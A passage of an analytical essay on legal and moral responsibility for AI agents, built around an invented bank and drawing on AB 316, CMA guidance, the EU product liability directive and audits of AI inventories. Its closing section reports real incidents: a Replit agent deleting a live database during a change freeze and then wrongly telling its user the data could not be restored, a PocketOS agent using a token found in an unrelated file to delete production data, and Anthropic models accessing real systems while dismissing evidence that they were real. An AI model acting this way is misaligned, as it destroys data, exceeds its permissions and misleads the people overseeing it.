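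AB 316 will probably have little immediate effect, since the Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had used the autonomy defence successfully. The law may matter more as agents become less predictable. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), another analysis of the bill, predicts cases in which an AI system does something that its owner did not want and that no human design choice explains. A bank could then argue that the harm was unforeseeable, which AB 316 allows. The customer would reply that this is the forbidden defence in different words, and a court would have to decide how to distinguish the two.

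### Advertising and consumer law

Consumer regulators have less need for new rules, because a misleading advert is misleading whether a person or an AI wrote it. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) takes this position in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026), telling businesses that they are responsible for an agent as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or supplies it.

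The guidance uses a marketing campaign as one of its examples. Prices must be accurate and include all unavoidable charges, discounts must be genuine, and paid endorsements must carry a label. A business can mislead customers by leaving something out, so an email that gives the right loan rate but omits a compulsory fee could break the law. The business should tell customers that they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions.

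The CMA expects someone with appropriate experience to review an AI-generated campaign regularly, particularly what it tells the public. If the agent makes mistakes, the business should correct its prompts or procedures quickly, especially when many people or vulnerable customers could be affected. The reviewer need not read all 2 million offers, but the campaign manager who knew how to judge a draft email may not have the experience to judge a pattern of offers across that many customers.

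Penalties can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, compared with 3% for a large firm that breaches the AI Act's high-risk duties. A bank with British customers could therefore be fined more for a misleading savings offer than for neglecting its duties on a credit agent in the EU.

### When an agent's promise binds the firm

A misleading email does not necessarily create a contract. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, explains that a contract made through an agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another, binds only if the agent had actual or apparent authority. Actual authority covers what the organisation allowed, while apparent authority covers what the other side could reasonably believe it had allowed. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act recognises contracts that software forms without any human awareness, according to *Delegating to Machines*, a set of slides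 on AI agents and the law. An American bank therefore could not escape a contract merely because nobody there had read the agent's email.

Suppose the bank has authorised its agent to offer a savings account at 3%. If a customer accepts that offer, the bank is bound. An offer of 5% exceeds the agent's actual authority, but if it comes from the bank's email address and the rate is believable, the customer has a good argument for apparent authority. An offer of 50% would be much harder to rely on. A limit recorded only in the bank's internal rules makes little difference, because the customer cannot see it.

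Customers may also deliberately push an agent beyond its limits. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, describes a customer who reportedly spent an hour persuading a small British firm's chatbot to raise a discount to 80%, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The firm cancelled it. The story comes from a social media post, but it illustrates the limit of apparent authority. A customer who had to argue for an hour to get a discount will struggle to show that they thought the firm had approved it.

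The legal route also affects how much the bank pays. Suppose a customer deposits €10,000 for a year because of the 5% offer, and the bank pays only 3%. If there is a contract, the bank owes the missing €200. If there is only a misrepresentation, as in Moffatt's case, compensation aims to put the customer where they would have been without the false statement. If they would otherwise have used a rival that paid 3.5%, they would receive €50. A clean trial of 5,000 emails could not rule out 1,200 serious errors. If each error affected one such customer, the bank would owe €240,000 under contract or €60,000 for misrepresentation.

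These rules treat the software rather like an employee, though a customer may be able to sue an employee personally. An AI agent has no money or legal personality, so if the firm escapes responsibility, the customer may have nobody left to sue.

Employers also do not normally answer for something an employee does entirely outside the job. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wonders whether owners of rogue AI will make the same argument. If courts accepted it, a firm would be least likely to be held liable when its agent had strayed furthest from its assigned work. The argument would be hard to make under the reasoning in Hamm, because the court refused to treat the chatbot as a third party.

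Intent is even harder to establish, and fraud normally requires someone to have meant to deceive. An employee who hides a fee from customers knows what they are doing, but an agent might stop mentioning the fee in its emails because customers then click more often, and nobody at the bank may have wanted or noticed the change. The bank could still have broken consumer law, but a customer who alleged fraud would struggle to identify whose intent to prove.

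### One owner with the power to stop the agent

Although a court can hold the bank responsible, a person still has to stop the agent. Baker Botts quotes a 1979 IBM training manual that concluded a computer must never make a management decision, because nobody can hold it accountable. By stage 4 the bank no longer follows that advice, so it needs a named person who accepts responsibility for explaining the agent's decisions.

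The agent should have one owner, because two owners may each assume that the other is watching it. Other people can have the power to stop the agent without sharing ownership. At stage 4 the head of marketing is the natural owner, since the agent is choosing marketing's offers. But the head of marketing also benefits when the agent sells more, so the risk manager who helped approve the change should be able to stop the agent too.

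The owner must be able to act without asking permission. If the agent sends 2 million offers evenly over ten days, it sends 200,000 a day, so an owner who discovers a fault and has to wait two days for a committee will let another 400,000 go out.

Ownership also has to change hands formally at each transition. Approval at a gate settles whether the agent may do more, but does not by itself ensure that the person answering for it knows its weaknesses. For the invented bank's move from stage 3 to stage 4, the handover record might read as follows:

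| Entry | What the bank records |
|---|---|
| New work | Choosing among twelve savings and card offers, at first for 50,000 customers; no loans or credit decisions |
| Outgoing owner | The campaign manager, who must still explain the agent's actions before 9:00 on 1 March |
| Incoming owner | The head of marketing, from 9:00 on 1 March; a named deputy covers absences |
| Power to stop | The owner, the deputy and the risk manager can each pause the agent or cut off its mailing access without anyone's consent |
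| Proof of that power | On 24 February the head of marketing paused the agent in a test, and it stopped sending within four minutes |
| Known faults | The agent favours channels with cheap clicks and few new customers; it has misquoted rates for joint accounts |
| Evidence handed over | Test results, logs, customer complaints, staff corrections and the history of model updates |
| Other users | Personnel uses the agent for job adverts; the head of personnel must sign a separate record by 15 March or lose access |
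| Next handover | Before any new purpose, or when the head of marketing changes jobs |
| Acceptance | Signed by both owners; until then the agent stays at stage 3 |

The campaign manager stays accountable for the earlier period because a manager could otherwise use a handover to leave problems behind. The entry on other users would have revealed the personnel department's unrecorded borrowing. The evidence would also help the bank in court. Baker Botts advises deployers to keep records of testing, monitoring, human oversight and model updates, because the defences still available under AB 316 depend on showing reasonable care.

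The record takes perhaps half a day to write, mostly because the outgoing owner has to find out what has gone wrong so far. If the campaign manager can't list any faults after a year of running the agent, the head of marketing should, before signing, ask who was checking it.

### Faults that the deployer cannot see

Critics object that a deployer may be unable to see or prevent a fault in the model. The bank did not train the model, cannot inspect its workings and may not know when the provider changes it. It seems unfair to blame the bank for a fault that only the provider could have found.

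The Hamm court answered that a company does not need to understand a fault to prevent the harm. The bank may never learn why its agent misquotes rates for joint accounts, but it can check each email against its list of rates and block any with a different rate. The court also thought Aesthetify should have expected patients to ask about its doctors' qualifications and could have tested the chatbot's answers before launch.

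That is persuasive for obvious questions, but the court gave too much weight to how easily Aesthetify fixed the problem. Being able to block one word after a complaint does not show that the company could have anticipated every other false answer from the chatbot. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, a law firm's commentary on the case, accepts that a company can hardly foresee them all and may learn of a breach only when the faulty answer appears.

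The bank's hardest faults are of this kind. If an unannounced model update led the agent to send the worst card offers to people short of money, every email would still pass a check on rates. By the time the bank found the pattern, some customers would have accepted the offers.

The objection is therefore strong on who was at fault and who should finally bear the cost, which is why some people would divide responsibility between suppliers and deployers. It is a much weaker reason to send the customer elsewhere, because the customer has no contract with the provider, while the bank can insist in its contract on notice of model updates and compensation for hidden faults. A small firm may be unable to get such terms from a large vendor, but it can still decide not to give wide powers to an agent it cannot inspect or test.

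### Owners without authority

The other objection is that a named owner may be little more than a scapegoat. This could happen at the invented bank, because its original records still name the campaign manager at stage 5. The manager never agreed to answer for credit decisions and probably lacks the power to stop them. Blaming the manager would punish someone without making the agent safer, and might protect the executives who expanded its work.

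A more senior owner does not automatically solve the problem. The head of marketing has the authority to stop the agent but may know less about it than the campaign manager does, and could end up owning thirty agents without time to examine any of them. The bank should therefore limit how many agents one person can own, and give owners staff to monitor each agent. A head of marketing who loses a bonus whenever the agent is offline will also be less willing to stop it.

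The bank can test whether an owner has real authority by seeing what happens when they use it. Suppose the head of marketing pauses the agent because of a suspicious pattern in its card offers, and the chief executive orders it restarted the same afternoon. The bank should record the order and the reasons for it, and the chief executive should answer for what the agent does from then on.

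## The view that responsibility should be divided according to control

The chief executive who orders a restart has to answer for the agent because they knew of the danger and could have left it switched off. Supporters of divided responsibility would apply the same test beyond the bank, blaming each party for the harm it could have foreseen and prevented. An AI agent usually involves several such parties. One company trains the model, another builds an agent around it, and the bank provides the customer data, sets the goal and decides how closely to monitor the agent.

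The view rests partly on fairness, since few people think it right to punish someone for what they could not have prevented. The view also has a practical basis. A company that replaces its model can warn 10,000 business customers with one email. Without a warning, each customer would have to keep testing its agent to discover the change. If the customers bear all the losses, the company has little reason to warn them.

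### When nobody has enough control

Dividing blame by control works only if somebody had control. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that with machines that learn, sometimes nobody does. The argument starts from the widely accepted condition that a person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely have acted differently. With ordinary machines, someone meets this condition because people know what the machine is supposed to do. If someone burns down their house while using a candle in the normal way, they are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

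Matthias then gives five premises about learning machines:

1. Programmers lose control over what they make. They can read a conventional program line by line, but they can find out what a neural network has learned only by testing how it behaves.
2. The machine's surroundings keep changing its behaviour after it goes into use.
3. A useful machine has to learn while it works. It learns by trial and error, so it will make mistakes.
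4. People often cannot supervise the machine, because it is too fast, has better information than they do, or would cost too much to watch.
5. Society cannot do without such machines, because simpler ones cannot handle the same tasks.

If all this is true, machines will increasingly do harm that nobody could have foreseen or prevented, and holding anyone responsible for it would be unjust. In one of the paper's examples, a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, who misses an important meeting as a result. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation.

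The premises fit the bank's agent rather poorly. Matthias had in mind machines that retrain themselves in use. A current agent may keep notes between tasks, but its underlying model normally changes only when the supplier replaces it. The premise about supervision includes cases where watching the machine is possible but too expensive, and a bank that saves money by not watching its agent can be held responsible for that choice. The premise that society cannot do without these machines is the weakest here. It may hold for a machine that diagnoses lung cancer where there is no pathologist, another of the paper's examples, but banks sold credit cards for decades without an agent to choose the offers.

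### Blame for choosing to deploy

Matthias concedes in a footnote that a lift manufacturer might be to blame for selling the lift without properly advertising its dangers, but treats this as a separate point. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) give this point much more weight in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that a military commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission can be culpable if it unlawfully kills civilians, as can a car company manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour.

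By this reasoning, people at the bank are to blame if they knew they could not predict the agent's decisions and let it decide about credit anyway, even if none of them could foresee which customer would get an unlawful offer. This is a good answer to the lift example, but it means the bank is to blame for taking the risk rather than for the unlawful offer. Another bank that took the same risk and was lucky therefore deserves just as much blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider the argument more controversial when applied to developers, who have less say in management decisions.

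Other philosophers accept that nobody will be to blame for some harms, and see little new in that. Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions. Society tolerates this if the risk is as low as technology allows and nobody bears an unfair share of it. But engineers broadly agree on what reasonable care means for a bridge, while what it means for an AI agent is disputed. Leaving the answer to technical experts would also let the people who build agents set the standard they are judged by.

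Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the original paper describes only one of four gaps. The bank could have at least three of them:

- **Culpability.** Nobody deserves blame, because nobody could have predicted or prevented the harm.
- **Moral accountability.** People cannot explain their own decisions to one another. A loan officer who relies on the agent may be unable to tell a customer why the bank turned them down.
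- **Public accountability.** Citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. This would arise if a state-owned lender used the agent.
- **Active responsibility.** The people who design or use the system do not know that preventing harm is their job, or lack the means or motivation to do it.

These gaps existed before learning machines. Large organisations have long had what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems responsible for it. Distinguishing the gaps matters because closing one can leave the others open. Even if a fund compensated every customer, nobody would be able to explain the decisions. The bank can do the most about the gap in active responsibility, because it can tell people their duties before anything goes wrong.

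A more recent paper, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), would replace the concept of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. The bank could face both. It may be unable to find out who caused an unlawful offer, and even if it can, the person who has to answer for it may not have been able to prevent it.

### The moral crumple zone

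The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that last position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human absorbs the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. The pilots made serious mistakes, but they had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude because the automation normally flew the plane, and it handed over control just when the speed readings had become unreliable. Accounts that blame only the pilots leave out the people who designed the system to work this way.

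Two people at the bank are obvious candidates for blame. The campaign manager signed for a trial but is still the recorded owner at stage 5. The manager at stage 2 approves emails in batches of 5,000, and with an hour for each batch has less than a second per email. If a new model puts a subtle mistake into some of them, an investigator will find the approver's signature more easily than any other evidence.

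An approver could also use this view as an excuse, by claiming they lacked control. But someone who had the time, information and power to refuse, and still signed without looking, did have control. An investigator therefore needs to ask what the approver could see, how long they had, and what would have happened if they had refused.

### Duties along the supply chain

If no single person had enough control, dividing responsibility in advance might help. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes a solution of this kind for opaque medical AI. For agents, someone first has to identify the parties. Singapore's framework distinguishes model developers, platform providers, toolmakers, companies that build agent systems, deployers and end users, and notes that one organisation may have several of these roles.

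However, IMDA does not give the outside companies duties of their own. The deployer remains accountable and has to settle the rest by contract. The middle column of the table is inferred from what each party does.

| Party | What it can usually control | What the framework expects |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, updates, notice of changes | Whatever its contract requires |
| Platform or tool provider | Hosting, connections, some of the logs | Whatever its contract requires |
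| System builder | The agent's instructions, tools and tests | Whatever its contract requires |
| Deployer | Purpose, customer data, permissions, monitoring | To remain accountable, and to obtain the information and controls it needs from the others |
| User inside the organisation | What to ask of the agent and whether to rely on the answer | To attend training, follow the rules and report faults |

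IMDA advises deployers to cover security, performance guarantees and data protection in these contracts, and to ask for features such as logs of the agent's tool calls. If a supplier won't provide these features, the deployer should consider another product or keep the agent away from sensitive data. This advice is sensible for a company with bargaining power. The framework is guidance for deployers, so it could hardly impose duties on a model developer in another country.

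In its July 2026 *Response to Consultation*, JPMorgan Chase told the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, that banks may depend on information only their suppliers have. It suggested policies under which suppliers would be expected to maintain minimum controls and share enough information with customers. JPMorgan has an interest in moving work to its suppliers, but if it cannot get everything it needs by contract, a smaller bank is unlikely to do better.

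Responsibility can also be unclear inside the bank. In the credit systems that Saxena describes, the product team owns the model, engineering owns the infrastructure and compliance owns the policy. When a customer or regulator challenges a decision, each team can credibly blame another. Because every team controls something, dividing responsibility by control could make this worse unless someone is also accountable for the combined result.

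PwC Singapore's arrangement for an agent that drafts internal reports avoids the problem. According to IMDA, a use case owner remains accountable for responsible use of the whole application. A risk team advises on controls, specialists check each draft, and the team that built the agent watches for changes to the model. The case study does not report how well this has worked, and a draft report is much less risky than a credit decision. But the bank could also make a particular team responsible for watching for model changes.

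Such a team would need to watch for more than unannounced model updates, because a supplier can also change the format in which its software returns data or withdraw a tool, as Saxena points out. The institutions that coped best assumed that anything outside their control could change without notice. The bank could check for such changes by giving its agent the same 200 invented loan applicants every night. If the decisions differ from the night before, someone should find out why before the agent handles real customers' applications in the morning.

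### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has written a form of control into its rules on defective products. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer must compensate people harmed by its defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly covers software. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, include software that customers use over the internet and treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer (European Union, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024).

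The biggest change for AI suppliers is how the directive treats updates. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. It cannot do so if the defect came from an update within its control, or from the lack of an update necessary for safety. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, so a supplier that can replace a model remains liable for defects in the replacement.

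Suppose a pharmacy uses an agent to remind patients when to take their medicine. After an update, the agent tells a patient to take a double dose, and the patient ends up in hospital. The patient has to prove that the agent was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. If the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes the defect. The court can also presume a defect or causal link that is likely but that the technology makes excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, and it is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

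A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and sells it or puts it into service, takes on the manufacturer's liability. Where product safety rules set no other threshold, a change counts as substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a danger. If the pharmacy had converted a marketing agent to send the reminders, it could be liable as a manufacturer, but it could avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it had not affected.

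The rules apply to products that companies market or first put into service from 9 December 2026. In May, the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the original wording, "after 9 December", to "after 8 December". Member states must pass their own laws to implement the directive, and not all of them have. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that it covers apps and AI from 9 December. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). A directive does not by itself create duties for private companies, so Austrian victims may have to rely on the old law for a while, although courts must interpret it in line with the directive where they can.

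None of this helps the bank's customers much. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. According to the recitals, purely financial loss and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves, and those are the harms a credit agent is most likely to cause. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses from its own AI agent, and notes that the directive does not cover lost money.

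The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. However, the Act mainly regulates companies' conduct and leaves compensation to other laws, so it offers little help to someone who has lost money.

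### One model update, divided three ways

Suppose the bank has moved its agent to stage 5 with the right approvals. The head of lending owns the agent, a risk manager approved it, and an outside firm built it on a model from a much larger supplier. On 3 September the supplier replaces the model without telling anyone. The agent begins to offer women smaller loans than men with the same finances, which is unlawful sex discrimination in the EU.

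The builder has a test that would reveal the difference but ran it only before launch. The risk manager's approval lapses if the model changes, but she or he never arranged a way to find out about changes. On 17 September a weekly report shows the gap. The head of lending asks for an explanation but leaves the agent running until 1 October. By then, 2,000 women have had to borrow the rest of what they needed elsewhere, at an extra cost of €150 each. The total loss is €300,000, half from before the report and half from after.

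Under a rule based on control, the supplier, the builder and the risk manager share the first €150,000 equally, because each could have prevented it. The head of lending is responsible for the rest, because he or she could have stopped the agent on 17 September. The bank would normally pay on behalf of its employees. A rule based on benefit divides responsibility according to profit. Suppose the bank earned €90,000 from the agent's loans that month, the builder €9,000 and the supplier €1,000. For a rule based on ability to pay, suppose the supplier has nine times the bank's assets and the builder has hardly any.

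| Party | By control | By benefit | By ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | €50,000 | €3,000 | €270,000 |
| Builder | €50,000 | €27,000 | Almost nothing |
| Bank | €200,000: €50,000 for the approver and €150,000 for the owner | €270,000 | €30,000 |

The supplier owes €3,000, €50,000 or €270,000 for failing to email a warning, depending on which rule applies. The benefit rule is the easiest to apply, because it requires financial accounts rather than an investigation, and the rule based on ability to pay makes it most likely that whoever owes the money can pay it. But under both, the supplier would owe the same amount whether or not it sent the warning. Only the control rule gives it a reason to send one. Under that rule, 30 days' notice might have reduced the supplier's share to zero, and the builder and the bank would have had to explain why they did not repeat the test.

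The control rule also has problems. The equal thirds are arbitrary, and a court could justify quite different shares. Someone also has to establish who knew what and when, which is why JPMorgan Chase recommends recording who authorised an agent's important actions and how its authority changed. The most serious problem is that a careless version of the rule rewards ignorance. If the head of lending had never opened the weekly report, they could claim they had no warning. The rule therefore has to cover what each party should have known as well as what it knew.

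### Who pays the customer

A woman who has lost €150 will not sue three companies to establish each one's share of responsibility. If she had to, each company could argue that the others had more control, and even California's AB 316 lets a defendant present evidence that someone else was at fault. Dividing responsibility could leave her worse off than a rule that holds the bank fully responsible.

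Joint liability largely solves this. Each responsible company owes the victim the full amount, and whichever one pays can try to recover the others' shares. The European Union uses this rule for defective products and does not let companies limit by contract what they owe an injured person. A similar rule for credit offers would let the customer claim €150 from the bank, which she can easily identify. If the builder went bankrupt, the bank would bear the €50,000 loss instead of the customers.

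The companies' contracts then determine who finally bears the cost, and the split can differ greatly from one based on control. Suppose the bank pays all €300,000 and claims €100,000 from the builder for the supplier's and builder's shares. Each seller's contract limits its liability to one year's fees, which are €108,000 for the builder and €12,000 for the supplier. The builder has to pay the full €100,000 but can recover only €12,000 from the supplier. It therefore loses €88,000, although it was no more to blame than the supplier and is the company least able to pay.

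Under the product liability directive, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its own product can agree in advance not to reclaim compensation from that company. That would protect a small firm from a large customer, but it would not help the builder here, whose problem is with a large supplier. The builder could ask for a higher limit on losses caused by unannounced updates, or at least for notice of them. If it gets neither, it should count the missing €38,000 as a cost of using that model.

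Insurance can pay victims even when nobody is at fault, and Matthias mentions it, along with taxation, as a way for society to spread the cost of such accidents. But *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), an industry notice to German insurance brokers, warns that the new product liability law could leave gaps in firms' existing policies. Brokers earn money from new policies, so the notice is weak evidence of how common such gaps are.

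A shared model also makes agents harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 400 banks, each with a one-in-fifty chance each year of losing €300,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about eight claims a year, totalling €2.4 million. But if all the banks use the same model and one update causes the same fault at every bank, the claims total €120 million. The insurer may then exclude losses from model updates, which are the losses the banks most need to insure.

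Insurance can also weaken the incentive to be careful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that compensation without fault may draw attention away from prevention, and that rich companies may simply pay. DeBardeleben argues that liability has to lead to controls before an agent acts, or it will matter mainly after the harm. An insurer could encourage such controls by charging the bank less if it tests the agent every night and stops it automatically when the results change.

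## Do organisations notice when a trial has become high-risk?

An insurer can reward the bank for testing its agent every night, but someone at the bank first has to realise that the agent's work is serious enough to need the tests. The views differ in how much they rely on someone noticing this. Approval gates rely on it completely, because nobody asks for approval of a transition they haven't noticed. Runtime checks and legal duties are meant to protect people even when nobody has noticed.

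In practice, runtime checks and legal duties both still depend on someone noticing the change. The personnel department's job adverts pass marketing's runtime checks until someone writes a rule for them. A bank that doesn't know its agent is high-risk won't carry out the duties that come with that status, though it may have to pay for the harm later. But a gate does nothing unless someone asks for it, so the more often organisations miss transitions, the less the bank should rely on gates alone.

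### What auditors and regulators found

The best evidence comes from auditors, because they check records instead of relying on what managers believe. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) examines how well the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, keeps its inventory, or internal list, of AI uses. IRS staff must add each use as soon as managers approve resources for it, and update the entry if the purpose or stage changes.

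By June 2025 the IRS's AI inventory listed 126 active uses, up from 10 in August 2022. Staff had added many of them late. For example, the IRS began work in November 2022 on a system that identifies possible insider threats, but did not list it until June 2025. Officials blamed some of the delays on federal rules that kept changing what agencies had to list. Other uses were missing, including tools that help build criminal cases. Officials told GAO they had not known that ID.me, a contractor that verifies taxpayers' identities, was using AI. In nearly 10% of the entries, staff had left out whether the use was active or what stage it had reached.

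One entry closely resembles the personnel department's borrowing of the marketing agent. The IRS developed an AI system to help select tax returns to audit for research. Two other parts of the agency now use it to select returns for audits meant to find people who have not complied with tax law. GAO wanted the three uses to have separate entries instead of sharing one, so that the IRS could assess the risks of each and decide whether it was "high-impact", the US government's label for uses that require minimum risk management practices. IRS officials disagreed. They knew about the expansion but did not regard it as a new use, because the goals were similar. If staff think the purpose is the same, a rule requiring them to report a new purpose can't help.

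The IRS also had fewer people to look for such changes. It stopped checking the quality of entries in early 2025 after losing staff, and suspended its central reviews of AI uses in March 2025. It restored some of those reviews for high-impact uses in February 2026. A second GAO audit, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that the Small Business Administration did not publish its first AI inventory until March 2026, although the government had been developing the requirement since 2020. Officials could not determine the reason for the delay because they lacked records and the responsible staff had changed.

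An agency can list all its AI systems and still fail to recognise which are the riskiest. FedScoop reports that most of the uses federal agencies listed for 2025 were still in pilots or earlier stages, and that agencies varied widely in how many they disclosed as high-impact. According to Government Executive (2026), the Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the government's 445 high-impact uses. Much of the difference may be real, since the department runs hospitals, but some agencies may also be labelling too few of their uses as high-impact.

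Evidence on financial firms is less precise but supports the same conclusion. In late 2025 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) examined a selection of the largest banks, insurers and pension funds it supervises. APRA (2026) found that firms were moving from internal experiments to uses that affect customers, and that many were trialling or introducing AI in areas such as loan applications. They had weak controls for monitoring systems after launch, changing them and retiring old ones. Many relied on checks at a single point in time, and few supplier contracts dealt specifically with model updates. APRA gives few numbers, and a regulator's warning letter concentrates on problems. But APRA examined the firms itself and has no commercial interest in selling software.

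### What surveys add

Surveys cover far more organisations than audits do, but they depend on what respondents know and are willing to admit. ISACA, which published *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026), is a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists. Deloitte is a consultancy that advises companies on AI. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, ran the other two surveys in the table for companies that sell software to find or control agents.

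| Survey | Sponsor | Sample | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA | ISACA itself | More than 3,400 professionals in IT audit, security and related fields | 12% have a documented process for shutting down AI systems and test it regularly; 56% don't know how quickly they could halt one |
| Deloitte | Deloitte itself | 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries | 21% have a "mature" governance model for agents |
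| Cloud Security Alliance | Token Security | 418 respondents | 68% are highly confident that they can see their agents; 82% found previously unknown agents in the past year |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | 15% say that at least 76% of their agents have a defined owner |

The vendors' surveys call for the most caution, because Token Security and Zenity gain customers when companies worry about agents they can't see. The term "unknown" is also broad, and could cover a harmless meeting assistant or an agent that decides about loans. A company that never searched would have found none, so the 82% partly reflects how many companies looked. It is still hard to reconcile with the 68% who were highly confident, since at least half of the respondents must have given both answers.

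ISACA's 56% figure has a different weakness because it measures what respondents know. A privacy specialist may not know how to stop a system that an engineer could quickly switch off. ISACA also sells training in this field. Its question about accountability is more useful here. Compare the Cloud reports that 20% of a European sample of 681 could not identify who would be accountable if an AI system caused harm.

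Organisations that do name someone may name the wrong person. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports a CSA survey that asked 228 professionals who is responsible when an agent does something unintended. Of these, 28% named security or IT, 25% named development or engineering, only 18% named business or product owners, and 15% were unsure. At the invented bank, an engineer might have to answer for an offer that marketing told the agent to make. Vendors also have an interest in this subject, and CSA names one, Aembit, as the sponsor of its report on agents' identity and access.

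Few organisations appear to review agents continuously after launch. In the Token Security survey, monitoring was mostly periodic (59%), and only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, according to The Paypers. In a separate CSA survey, run with the identity software company Strata, 21% kept a real-time list of their agents.

Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share of organisations unable to tell whether employees used unapproved AI tools rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026. The software company AvePoint commissioned the report. Its interest was the same in both years, so it is less likely to explain the increase, which makes the trend more useful than either year's figure.

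These surveys suggest that incomplete lists and unclear ownership are common, even if the vendors' percentages are too high. But none of the figures measures how often an organisation recognises that a trial has become high-risk. The bank could list its marketing agent, name the campaign manager as owner and review it every quarter, and so answer every survey question well, while the personnel department spends money on job adverts.

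### Three trials that reached real systems

Incidents show more about how people miss the point at which a trial becomes high-risk. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database during an experiment by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and that a freeze on all changes was in force. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he restored it by hand.

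PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine task for the company in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing. According to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), the agent's credentials failed to match, and it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token (a digital key) it found in an unrelated file. The volume had the same name in the test and live systems. The agent deleted the live database and its backups within nine seconds, which caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

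The third case involves tests of AI models' hacking skills. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. According to its September assessment, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned, partly because they tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real.

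| Question | Replit | PocketOS | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stage did people think they were in? | An experiment, with the live system frozen | Routine work on a test copy | A closed simulation |
| What made the effects real? | The agent could still change live data | The token also worked on the live system | The internet connection was open |
| Who had approved the access? | Lemkin let the agent work on the project, but had forbidden changes | Someone created the token, apparently for a much smaller job | Nobody knowingly |
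| Who answered afterwards? | Replit's chief executive | PocketOS's founder, who also blamed his suppliers | Anthropic |

In all three cases, people relied on a description of the trial's stage that nothing enforced. The agent could still delete data during Lemkin's freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. NDTV reports that he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

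At PocketOS, a token created to add and remove web domains carried very broad powers, including the power to delete storage, according to a post on bubbles.town. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Crane, blames the maker of the coding agent and Railway, the company that hosted the data. Railway let one command delete a volume without confirmation and stored the backups on the same volume, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The complaint is fair, but PocketOS had also left the token where the agent could find it. According to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), Railway's chief executive helped to restore data, while Crane had to explain the outage to his customers.

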